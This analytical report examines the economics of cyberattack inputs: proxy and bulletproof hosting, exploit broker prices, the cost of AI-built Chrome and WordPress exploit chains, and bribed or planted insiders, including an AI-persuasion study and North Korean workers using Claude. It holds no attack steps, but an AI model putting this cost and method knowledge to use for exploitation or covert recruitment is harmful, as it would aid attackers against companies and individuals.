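Defenders block addresses they have linked to attacks, so an address loses value with use. One proxy vendor in Deloitte's survey charged 30 cents to use a hijacked machine for a day, plus 15 cents if the machine had joined the network within the past 24 hours. Customers paid 50 percent more for a machine that defenders had had less time to notice. Server maintenance can't restore an address that defenders distrust, so the operator has to find another.

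Finding another relay is partly labor, though. A network of 1,000 relays that last 30 days on average needs about 33 new ones a day. If defenders cut that average to 10 days, it needs 100 a day. AI could do the extra searching and hijacking as long as there are enough vulnerable devices. An attacker who needs relays in one particular city or on one company's network has far fewer to choose from.

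A bulletproof host also needs a government that will leave it alone, which depends on politics, corruption or indifference rather than on the skill of the host's administrators. Recorded Future names China, the Middle East and Eastern Europe as regions where criminals could rent servers from tolerant providers. Customers also have to trust the host, because it can see who pays and may give its records to the police.

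Criminals and states often rent from the same suppliers. According to Chainalysis, leaked records from 2025 show that Charming Kitten, an Iranian state group also known as APT35, used commercial hosting and proxies. Sharing suppliers keeps prices down and hides spies among ordinary criminals, but one supplier's closure can disrupt all its customers. Google took action against one such supplier, IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy service that advertised millions of household connections for rent in any given week. Google found that IPIDEA's operators also controlled several other proxy brands, so an attacker who rented from two of those brands as a precaution might still have depended on one supplier.

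In 2025 governments also sanctioned three bulletproof hosts: Zservers, Aeza and Media Land. Chainalysis says that the sanctions and that year's police raids raised attackers' costs but did not drastically reduce the number of attacks. After a raid, criminals have to rebuild their tools, their hosting and their relationships with people they trust. AI can help them rebuild tools and hosting faster, but the relationships still depend on reputation.

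The evidence that AI has already made infrastructure cheaper is much weaker than the evidence that it has made access cheaper. Chainalysis links AI-assisted tools to the falling price of footholds, but attributes the 2025 changes in hosting and proxies to sanctions, raids and takedowns. In the models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI helps most at three stages of an attack, which do not include command and control. Rental prices are already so low that AI's effect would probably appear first in how quickly attackers replace lost relays.

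## Exploits and zero-days

Exploits can cost far more than footholds or servers, and nearly all of their production cost is research and engineering. This work suits AI unusually well because researchers can attack a copy of the software on their own machines, where failed attempts alert nobody, and can tell whether an exploit works by running it. They don't have to win anyone's trust or go near the target. Cheap AI labor can therefore replace more of the work behind exploits than behind any other input attackers buy.

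### From a flaw to a full chain

Many software flaws only crash the program, and an exploit for a more useful flaw may break only one layer of protection. Chrome, for example, runs web page code inside two nested sandboxes, which separate a hacked page from the rest of the computer. To take over the computer, an attacker needs a full chain, a set of exploits that together break every layer.

Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code* describes a flaw that Australian researcher Arni Hardarson found in a software library written in 1999. The flaw let an attacker run code inside Chrome's sandbox, but it was not a full exploit chain, because installing malware would generally have required a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

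Price lists also distinguish exploits by what they do. Remote code execution exploits run the attacker's program on someone else's machine. Local privilege escalation exploits give an intruder who is already on a machine more control over it. A one-click exploit works only if the victim opens something, while a zero-click exploit needs no action from the victim and costs much more.

An N-day exploit is much easier to produce than a zero-day because the vendor's patch shows researchers which code was wrong. It is worth less because it fails on patched machines.

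### What the buyer pays for

In *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026), which draws on talks by the exploit researcher Mark Dowd, the security entrepreneur Casey Ellis argues that a flaw is worth only the payoff its user can expect from it. The news site ForkLog likewise says that demand centers on the period of access before anyone notices. The payoff depends on how reliable the exploit is, how many others have it and how long it will last. Research time sets a floor under the price, since few people would spend a year on something that sells for less than a year's pay.

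In *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, Dolan-Gavitt (2026) estimates that before language models, a team of four needed about six to nine months to develop a full Chrome chain. That is two to three person-years, which put that floor at $400,000 to $600,000, using the $200,000 salary assumed earlier for vulnerability researchers.

Reliability matters because an exploit that fails can crash the program and warn the victim. d'Antoine (2026) writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* that buyers generally cannot inspect an exploit before they pay for it, and that it may lose value while they hesitate. Buyers therefore pay partly for the seller's reputation.

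An exploit can sell for more if it stays secret. Google pays up to $250,000 for a full Chrome exploit chain, then fixes the vulnerabilities. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that supplies institutional clients, lists $1.5 million for a desktop Chrome chain that stays secret. The sixfold difference compensates the seller for secrecy, for meeting the broker's quality requirements, and perhaps for discomfort about how the clients will use the exploit.

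TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* makes a similar comparison between broker prices and prizes at the company's Pwn2Own hacking contests. TrendAI, a unit of Trend Micro, also runs a program that buys flaws and reports them to vendors. Brokers offer roughly 20 to 40 times the prize money for phone exploit chains, but only two to five times as much for home router exploits. The phone figure overstates the value of secrecy because brokers' top prices are for zero-click attacks, while the contest's phone category does not specify zero-click.

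Nobody can guarantee how long an exploit will last. The vendor may find the flaw, another researcher may report it, or a careless customer may expose it. Hardarson did not know that attackers were already using the flaw he reported, and his report ended their exploit's useful life.

### Brokers' lists and underground offers

TrendAI compiled brokers' published prices as of early 2026. The underground prices come from BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, as reported in CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026). BI.ZONE analyzed offers on criminal forums and channels for its study *Threat Zone 2026*.

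| Product | Crowdfense | Zerodium's last public list | Underground, BI.ZONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone zero-click chain | $5–7 million | $2 million | – |
| Android zero-click chain | $5 million | $2.5 million | – |
| Chrome full chain on a desktop computer | $1.5 million | $500,000 | – |
| Remote code execution in WordPress | $500,000 | – | – |
| Zero-day in corporate network equipment | Up to $100,000 | – | $50,000 to over $100,000 |
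| Zero-day privilege escalation | $100,000 (Windows or Linux) | – | $50,000 to over $100,000 |
| Known flaws in web applications | – | – | $500–$10,000 |

Zerodium was the first company to publish a full price chart for zero-days. Crowdfense's prices for the same products are two to three and a half times higher. However, those prices come from a 2024 purchasing program, so they are weak evidence of how AI affected the market in 2026.

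Much of the apparent hundredfold gap between what government suppliers and criminals pay for exploits comes from comparing different products. Asking prices for exploits that target corporate network equipment or escalate privileges are about the same in both markets. The multimillion-dollar prices are for exploit chains for phones and browsers, which have no counterpart in BI.ZONE's price ranges. Intelligence services want to follow one careful person for months without being noticed, and that person's phone is often the best place to do it. A ransomware group can make its money from companies with neglected servers.

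*Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются* (Antipov, 2026) reports that WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, accounted for 15 percent of the underground zero-day offers that BI.ZONE studied between January and October 2026. Nearly all of these offers concerned add-ons by other developers, and only one seller claimed a flaw in the core program. Crowdfense's $500,000, by contrast, is for WordPress itself, which runs on hundreds of millions of sites.

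The prices also mean different things. Crowdfense's list shows what a broker might pay a researcher for an exploit that passes its checks, and the broker's clients presumably pay more. Underground prices are asking prices, and BI.ZONE does not independently confirm that the exploits work as advertised. Individual listings are close to BI.ZONE's ranges, however. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) records a zero-day in Joomla, a competitor of WordPress, offered for $80,000. In the company's *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026), a seller wanted $11,000 for a flaw that he said affected more than 1,000 systems, or at most $11 per system.

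TrendAI considers exploits for firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network underpriced for the access they give. Attackers have used one such exploit against hundreds of victims. If a $100,000 exploit is used against 200 victims, it costs $500 per victim, about as much as a cheap foothold from an access broker.

### Stolen exploits

A buyer can also pay for an exploit that the seller did not develop. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, acquired eight zero-day exploits from Peter Williams, an executive at a US defense contractor, who went to prison for supplying them. On February 24, 2026, the United States sanctioned the broker and its head, Sergey Zelenyuk. According to Rescana's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* (2026), this was the first time a law that protects American intellectual property was used against a foreign exploit broker.

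An employee who steals exploits needs a price that covers the risk of prison, but not the research, which his employer has already paid for. Cheaper research would not reduce that risk, but it would make stolen exploits less attractive to a broker who could have new ones built for little money. The original customers also lose the exclusivity they believed they had paid for, since a Russian broker can resell the exploits.

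Some targets remain very valuable. In March 2025, Operation Zero advertised up to $4 million for a full exploit chain against the messaging service Telegram.

### What AI-built exploits cost in 2026

In 2026, several security companies published the cost of their AI experiments. Some experiments found a flaw, while others produced a working exploit or exploit chain.

| Experiment | Starting point | Result | AI cost | Human work |
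|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, August | Current Chrome | Full chain of three zero-days | About $40,000 | Researchers directed the search for six days |
| Searchlight Cyber, July | Current WordPress | Working chain of zero-days | About $25 | Setup, plus a day to understand the result |
| Hacktron | Known flaws in an outdated Chrome | Working N-day exploit | $2,283 | About 20 hours |
| Xint, September | A Chrome flaw already known to Xint | Found the flaw again | $4.24 | Choosing the target |

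XBOW's experiment is the best evidence on expensive exploits, because Google checked the result, fixed all three flaws and paid its top reward of $250,000. Its researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. They ran parallel searches with narrower goals, such as escaping one of the sandboxes, and joined the results, rather than asking one AI agent to attack Chrome from start to finish. The agents read source code, tested ideas and wrote the first versions of each stage. The researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' findings and decided which parts to combine.

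At $200,000 a year, six working days would cost about $4,600 for one researcher and about $18,500 for four. Adding the AI charges brings the total to between $45,000 and $58,500. The chain was therefore roughly 7 to 13 times cheaper than Dolan-Gavitt's estimate for a team without AI. That estimate comes from XBOW, which sells automated hacking tests and benefits from a large gap between the two costs.

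The six days also followed months of preparation. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months. If four people worked on that first chain, their pay came to about $133,000. Adding all of that to the cost of the second chain would reduce the saving to a factor of between two and three and a half. An attacker who built many chains could spread this cost across them.

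Another team's experience suggests that the saving also varies with the method. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a Chrome exploit chain of five flaws that took three months part-time in spring 2026, even though AI tools did most of the work. The chain earned $117,000 in rewards.

The WordPress result was far cheaper. In Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), a researcher gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a stronger setting of the same model, WordPress's source code and let up to four agents search it. The model found a way to read the site's database without a password. After a further request, it took about four more hours to turn this into control of the whole site. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* puts the total at just over ten hours.

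The $25 is half of one week's allowance under a $200 monthly subscription, so it may be less than the same computing would cost at normal rates. It also excludes the time of the researcher, who spent the next day working out what the model had done. At $200,000 a year, that day cost about $770, or about 30 times the AI charge. The company was also writing about an attempt that succeeded. If 99 similar attempts on other programs had found nothing, the AI cost per success would have been $2,500, which is 0.5% of Crowdfense's $500,000.

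*The falling cost of a hack* describes a narrower test, in which Xint gave seven publicly available models the task of finding one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in their training data. An earlier model had run for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it, but in July one found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI tools for finding flaws, and it already knew this flaw existed. An attacker searching for unknown flaws also pays for the searches that find nothing. If one in 100 searches succeeded, at $4.24 per search, each flaw would cost $424 to find, before any work on an exploit.

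Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported the broadest results. Early in 2026, it described an exploit by Claude that worked only in a test environment lacking some modern browser protections, and said that Claude was not yet writing full chains. By October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presented five attack chains by an unreleased research model, including one-click attacks on Chrome and Safari and a zero-click attack on Linux. A public price list does little to help estimate what such a model would save an attacker who could not get access to it.

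### The human work that remained

When AI can easily generate candidate flaws, checking them becomes the slow part. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidates in six months, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. If each of the remaining 23,000 took an hour, one full-time reviewer would need more than 11 years. According to TrendAI, every team at a 2026 Pwn2Own contest used language models and reported many false alarms when looking for flaws.

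Attackers have less checking to do than Anthropic, which has to avoid wasting the time of the volunteers it reports flaws to. An attacker can discard doubtful candidates and keep the first one that works. The AI model can also test its own findings. In the WordPress case, the researcher doubted the first result until the model used it to steal an email address from a test site he had set up.

The human guidance needed to write an exploit also fell within a few months. Hacktron, a company that builds AI hacking tools, first used Claude Opus 4.6 against the old copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* says that a researcher spent about 20 hours over a week getting the model out of dead ends. At $100 an hour, his time would have cost $2,000, nearly as much as the AI. Three months later, Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*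 reported that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra needed three days and few hints to write an exploit from patched flaws in a recent version of Chrome. Grok 4.5 and a weaker setting of GPT-5.6 Sol got stuck on the same task.

These researchers already knew what a working exploit should look like and could tell when a model was wasting time. A criminal without that knowledge would probably spend more on AI and fail more often. In May 2026, Google announced the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool. The group planned to use it against many victims, but mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered with that plan.

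### Cheap exploits for known flaws

Exploiting an N-day takes less work from AI than exploiting a zero-day because the patch narrows the search. ExploitBench, a test described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, gives models 41 known flaws in V8 and scores how far they get toward running their own code. Anthropic's Mythos reached the highest level on 21 of them with occasional human hints, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two. These results come from the first half of 2026, before GPT-5.6.

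Defenders therefore have less time to install patches. Searchlight Cyber withheld its WordPress findings over a weekend so that site owners could update. During that weekend, Hacktron and Calif each reproduced the full chain on their own.

States use AI for the same purpose. SecurityWeek, citing Google's research, reported that the North Korean group APT45 sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. Google considered the resulting collection of exploits impractical to manage without AI. Such a group would not have paid people to do this work, so AI enlarges its arsenal rather than reducing its spending.

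### Steady prices and the half-day

BI.ZONE found that underground exploit prices in 2026 were about the same as before, although cheaper production should eventually lower them. Exploits' share of forum advertisements fell from 18 percent in 2025 to 13 percent. BI.ZONE attributes this to the more frequent blocking of large forums, which pushed sellers into private channels. It thinks demand stays stable because known AI tools cannot yet write a working exploit from start to finish, so attackers still have to go to specialists.

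BI.ZONE's statement was already doubtful as a description of the technology when it appeared in the summer of 2026. Searchlight Cyber had published its WordPress chain in July, and XBOW built its Chrome chain in early August. The statement may still be true of most criminals, who lack the skill to direct a model and may not have access to a suitable one. According to Techzine, GPT-5.6 Sol permits a fairly wide range of security work, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does not.

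Steady asking prices are also weak evidence of steady value. Sellers can leave prices unchanged while selling less, or discount privately. Prices could stay level if AI made exploits cheaper to produce while more criminals wanted to buy them.

Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research, an American security company, expects AI to reduce what an exploit is worth even before anyone else finds the flaw it uses. She calls an exploit a half-day if the vendor doesn't know about the flaw but it lies in software that AI models search heavily. A zero-day commands a high price because the supplier and the customer assume that only they know about it. With a half-day they can't assume this, so they have to expect from the start that the exploit will stop working sooner. Exploits for the most popular software have the highest prices, and they are also the most exposed because that software attracts the most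 searching.

Buyers of half-days also now have to consider whether they could produce the exploit themselves and whether a rival might already have it. If the researcher used someone else's model, the model's owner might also have seen the flaw. D'Antoine expects a volatile market that could quickly have too many or too few exploits, depending on the product and on which AI models are available, but she does not conclude that half-days are worthless.

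She bases her argument on reasoning about the market and doesn't compare sale prices before and after. But Anthropic changed its own disclosure rules for a similar reason. It says that as AI models improve, different finders increasingly report the same flaws. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). XBOW ran into the same problem when one version of its chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws. The team replaced that part with a backup.

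Even if a flaw is found sooner, an exploit for it keeps working until someone fixes the flaw and users install the fix. Anthropic was still holding reports of serious flaws that were more than 90 days old. Large vendors are faster. Google fixed two of XBOW's three flaws within four weeks of the team completing its chain, and now uses AI agents to write, criticize and test fixes for Chrome. Half-days should therefore lose value faster in well-maintained products than in poorly maintained software.

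Underground offers seem to fit this pattern, though the evidence is poor. BI.ZONE tried to match the zero-days advertised between January and October 2026 to flaws that had since become public. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* reports that BI.ZONE could make the comparison for 70 percent of the advertisements, and that 77 percent of those still matched no publicly described flaw in November. Nearly half of the unmatched offers dated from the first half of the year, so those flaws had apparently stayed secret for more than four months. Some of them may never have existed, since a flaw invented by the seller would also have no public description.

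### Google's count of exploited flaws

If AI had already made zero-days plentiful for attackers, investigators should be finding many more of them in real attacks. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's figures for January 2025 to August 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
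| Exploited flaws | 127 (all of 2025) | 141 (January–August 2026) |
| Exploited zero-days per month | 8 (2025) | 11 (2026) |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high risk | 28 (all of 2025) | 75 (January–August 2026) |

Disclosures more than doubled within eight months, while exploited zero-days rose by about 40 percent from one year to the next. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. A rate of eleven a month would bring the 2026 total to 132.

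Google's researchers suggest that N-days account for most of the growth in exploitation, possibly because attackers use AI to turn patches and public descriptions into exploits. The monthly averages show only a narrow majority. Exploited flaws of all kinds rose by 7 a month, from 10.6 to 17.6, with N-days contributing about 4 of the increase and zero-days about 3. N-days grew much faster in relative terms, more than doubling.

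Attackers can use flaws that defenders discover. For example, Hacktron's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week.

Google's count supports part of d'Antoine's argument, because more flaws are becoming public and attackers are using more of them after disclosure. It doesn't show that zero-days have lost value, since it has no data on prices or on how long attackers had used each flaw. It also misses attacks that nobody noticed, where an expensive zero-day worked as intended. Only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were seen in attacks, so the number of flaws AI finds is a poor guide to the number of useful exploits.

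### When production costs fall tenfold and exploits last half as long

Suppose a browser exploit chain costs $500,000 to develop and lasts 24 months on average. An attacker who always wants a working chain then pays about $20,800 a month. If AI cuts the development cost to $50,000 but rediscovery halves the expected life to 12 months, the monthly cost falls to about $4,200. This is a fivefold reduction, compared with a tenfold reduction in development cost.

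A buyer may do much worse. Suppose the chain sells for $1.5 million, with the same $500,000 for development plus a $1 million premium for scarcity, secrecy and risk. The table shows what happens if the seller passes on all the development savings but treats the premium in different ways.

| | Price before | Price after | Monthly cost before | Monthly cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker develops the chain | $500,000 | $50,000 | $20,800 | $4,200 |
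| Attacker buys it, and the premium stays the same | $1.5 million | $1.05 million | $62,500 | $87,500 |
| Attacker buys it, and the premium halves | $1.5 million | $550,000 | $62,500 | $45,800 |

If the premium stays at $1 million, the buyer pays 40 percent more per month even though the chain has become much cheaper to develop. The premium has to fall by 30 percent, to $700,000, to keep the buyer's monthly cost unchanged. A shorter life would probably lower the premium, because customers will not pay as much for a chain that may stop working within a year, and they also have a stronger reason to develop their own. Brokers would then keep mainly the customers who cannot direct AI research themselves or who need a chain immediately.

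Expected life matters less for a short operation. If the risk of losing the chain is the same every month and the attacker needs it for three months, the chance that it survives that long falls from 88 to 78 percent when the average life drops from 24 to 12 months. The expected cost of getting one chain that survives falls nearly ninefold, from about $567,000 to $64,000. A thief who wants to break in once would therefore keep almost all of the saving, while an intelligence service that wants to watch someone for years would keep about half.

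A service with a stockpile would have to replace chains more often. With 20 chains, it would lose 10 a year before the change and 20 a year afterward, but replacing them would cost $1 million a year instead of $5 million. An agency that had bought flaws, as the NSA did under GENIE, would also have more reason to use them soon, before someone else found them.

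## Recruited and planted insiders

An employee with a valid login can save an attacker the cost of an exploit. Employees can also supply information that no exploit can reach, such as a technique that colleagues have discussed but never written down. Attackers get this help by tricking, bribing or coercing an employee, or by placing their own person in the job. Tricking an employee takes little besides skilled work. A bribe or a plant also requires someone willing to risk prison, and coercion requires a threat that the employee believes.

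### Tricks, bribes, threats and plants

| Method | What the attacker pays for | Who takes a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee | Research, a believable story, messages and calls | The attacker; the employee doesn't know of any |
| Bribing an employee | The same work, plus compensation for the danger | The employee and the recruiter |
| Coercing an employee | Finding or creating something to threaten the employee with | The employee, unwillingly, and whoever makes the threat |
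| Placing one's own person | Training, a convincing career history and a long wait | The planted person |

Tricks include phishing messages and elicitation, the intelligence services' term for steering an innocent-looking conversation toward a secret. The attacker needs the employee's position but pays nothing for it.

Coercing an insider takes power as well as labor. RAND notes that even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten violence, while a state can arrest relatives. AI could research an employee's debts or family but could not jail anyone.

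Placing a candidate is expensive the first time but becomes cheaper with repetition. Many employers select people by similar criteria, so a state can train a pool of agents before it has chosen a target. Sending one of them to a particular company then costs far less than training one.

Recruiters can combine bribes with deception. They don't have to reveal whom they work for or what they want, and RAND describes how they fit the story to the employee's beliefs. For example, someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive might help a supposed campaign for transparency. Employees don't ask to be paid for a risk they don't know about, so a good lie lowers the risk premium in the bribe. The attacker spends less on the bribe but needs skilled work to deceive the employee, and AI can make that work cheaper.

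### What attackers have offered and paid

In July 2025, someone using the name Syndicate contacted Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent. Tidy writes in *'You'll never need to work again'* that the sender offered him 15 percent of any ransom for access to his computer. NDTV's *Criminals Offer Reporter 'Life-Changing' Money To Hack BBC* gives a range of 15 to 25 percent and reports that the gang claimed links to Medusa, a ransomware group. According to HaystackID, a data services company, the criminals also offered to deposit half a bitcoin, about $55,000, before any break-in.

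A share of an ordinary ransom is worth much less than the tens of millions of pounds the criminals spoke of. With the 2025 median payment of $59,556 and 28 percent of victims paying, a 25 percent share would average about $4,200 per attack. The deposit would be 13 times that amount, and 125 times the $439 that brokers ask on average for access to a company. Offering such a deposit would make sense only if the victim were unusually rich or the criminals never meant to pay it.

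A 2020 attempt to recruit a Tesla employee allows a comparison between the price of an insider and the price of malware. According to the FBI's complaint, a Russian man offered the employee $1 million to put malware on the company's network, and said the custom malware would cost $250,000. If those were the only expenses, the employee's payment would be 80 percent of the total, and free malware would cut the total by only 20 percent.

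Bribes can be much smaller where wages are low. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support contractors to copy customers' data and then demanded $20 million. A lawsuit by customers against the outsourcing company TaskUs alleges that one worker received $200 for each photograph of an account.

| Insider | Amount | Result | Type of source |
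|---|---|---|---|
| BBC reporter, 2025 | 15–25% of a ransom, with about $55,000 in advance | Refused | His own account and secondary reports |
| Tesla employee, 2020 | $1 million | Refused | FBI complaint |
| Coinbase support contractor | $200 per photograph | Allegedly paid | Civil lawsuit |
| US Navy sailor who spied for China, 2021–2023 | $14,866 | Paid | Guilty plea |
| Kevin Mallory, former CIA officer who spied for China, 2017 | $25,000 | Paid | Criminal trial |
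| Aldrich Ames, CIA officer who spied for Moscow, 1985–1994 | About $2.5 million | Paid | Estimate in a news timeline |

Eighty percent of American spies since 1990 received no payment, according to a Defense Department study that the Federation of American Scientists summarized. Ames was unusually well paid. He volunteered at the Soviet embassy in Washington and received $50,000 at first, according to the news site GantNews. His total pay averages about $280,000 for each year of spying.

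That study, by PERSEREC, the department's personnel security research center, found no American known to have been paid for spying since 2000. Money remained a common motive, but divided loyalties had become more important. The study ended in 2007, so it doesn't cover the later payments to Mallory and the sailor. Its database covered 173 people and relied largely on open sources, according to the abstract reproduced by beSpacific. It therefore leaves out uncaught spies, who may have earned more or less.

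An intelligence service has expenses even when a source is unpaid, because it has to find the person or check that a volunteer isn't a trap, then arrange communications, assess the information and keep the source safe.

### The cost of spotting, handling and failure

The leaked US intelligence budget for 2013 gives a rough idea of that expense. According to the Washington Post, the CIA had $2.3 billion for human intelligence operations, about 3.5 times the budget of the NSA's GENIE program, and another $2.5 billion for security, logistics and other support. It had $68.6 million for creating and maintaining officers' false identities. The published figures don't show how much went to sources. If the agency had paid 1,000 sources as much per year as Ames received, those payments would have used about 12 percent of the $2.3 billion.

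Placing an insider can be expensive even when the person does very little. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that it took multiple front companies to get Stuxnet's supposed mechanic into the Iranian plant, so his pay would be a very poor guide to the cost of his access.

Failed recruitment attempts also cost money, and they can warn the target. Tidy told the BBC's security team about Syndicate, according to the security company Aviatrix. The Tesla employee told his employer, and the FBI arrested the recruiter.

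The table uses assumed figures to show how the expenses interact. One approach in ten succeeds, and each approach costs $20,000 in research and conversation. A recruited employee receives $50,000 and takes another $50,000 of work to handle. Of the people who refuse, 30 percent report the approach, and each report costs the attacker $100,000 in abandoned identities, servers and opportunities. The middle column applies the savings formula, with AI taking over 90 percent of the labor at 5 percent of its cost. In the last column, AI also persuades twice as many people.

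| Average cost of one recruited employee | People do the work | AI does most of it | AI also doubles the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches needed | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Labor | $250,000 | $36,250 | $21,750 |
| Payment to the employee | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Losses from reported approaches | $270,000 | $270,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $570,000 | $356,250 | $191,750 |

The payment is less than a tenth of the original cost. Cheaper labor alone cuts the cost of recruitment by a factor of 1.6. Doubling the success rate as well cuts it by a factor of three, mainly because fewer people refuse and report the approach. AI's persuasiveness could therefore reduce the cost more than its cheaper labor does.

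Even so, an attacker who needs someone at one particular company would probably attract attention. The chance that nobody reports an approach is 24 percent after four refusals and 4 percent after nine. A ransomware group that will take an insider at any company can approach employees at hundreds of them, so a report at one does little to warn the others. Rapid7's *When the Call Comes from Inside* (2025) describes insider recruitment as a growing ransomware tactic that extends beyond the BBC case.

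### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on AI's persuasiveness comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, matched several leading AI models against people with increasing skill and preparation.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, then rated their agreement again. Software randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about something neutral. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

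The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for a second experiment after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how much opinions shifted compared with the neutral chat.

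| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Canvassers were paid £140 an hour, or about £23 for a typical ten-minute conversation.

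The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

A covert recruiter posing as a consultant would soon look suspicious if every reply came within a second and ran to 300 words. At a believable pace, the AI in this study was only as persuasive as a coached elite debater. Using it would still save an attacker a great deal of labor, because the attacker could run thousands of such conversations at once.

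The experiments differ greatly from recruiting a spy. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and they risked at most £1. Nobody asked them to break the law, betray colleagues or keep a secret. They are more like employees who give away confidential details in conversation, who often see no risk either.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. This suggests that AI could tell a recruiter's false story convincingly, although an employee can look up a supposed client more easily than a policy statistic.

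The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A source who copies documents for years needs continuing reassurance, and the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would provide it.

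### From an online message to a working source

Intelligence services already approach people online in large numbers. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2023 that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. According to US court documents, a Singaporean man working for Chinese intelligence advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 résumés, 90 percent of them from American military and government personnel with security clearances.

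AI could cheaply do the labor of reading 400 résumés and writing a suitable message to each applicant. It can also help create a fake recruiter. In 2019, the Associated Press described a LinkedIn profile for "Katie Jones", whose photograph experts believed was computer-generated. The profile was connected to officials and policy experts in Washington. It showed that a fake person could get a first response, but there is no public evidence that anyone was recruited through it.

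In Mallory's case, recruitment began online but continued in person. A Chinese recruiter reached him through LinkedIn in February 2017, and he then traveled to Shanghai to meet his contacts and came back with a phone for secret messages. Meeting in person lets a service judge whether a source is genuine and lets the source judge the people making the promises. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to people whom the target already knows and trusts.

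Criminals can replace some trust with money, which was presumably the purpose of the bitcoin deposit offered to Tidy. A deposit protects against nonpayment but not against arrest, and Mallory received a 20-year sentence. AI can remove the recruiter's risk by letting him work from abroad, but the employee's risk remains, whether he demands compensation for it or fails to notice it.

### North Korean IT workers

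Among insiders, those planted in remote jobs have benefited most from AI. North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in such jobs under false identities, mainly to earn money for the government. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that some of them had used its Claude models to win and keep positions at large American technology companies. According to Anthropic, they could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without AI. North Korea had previously trained such workers for years, so its training capacity limited their number.

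The cost of these plants is unusual because the target pays their salaries. An Arizona woman kept company laptops running in her home so that workers abroad appeared to be in the United States. According to the Justice Department, her scheme involved 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. A government with that income gains more from using AI to place additional workers, or to let one worker hold several jobs, than from using it to reduce the cost of a plant.

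The Arizona woman was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison. AI can answer interview questions and write code, but someone in the right country still has to receive the laptop, and the scheme often needs a real person's identity, lent or stolen. The attacker has to pay willing helpers for the risk they take. The scheme also depends on employers never meeting their staff, so an in-person identity check can defeat it however good the applicant's AI is.

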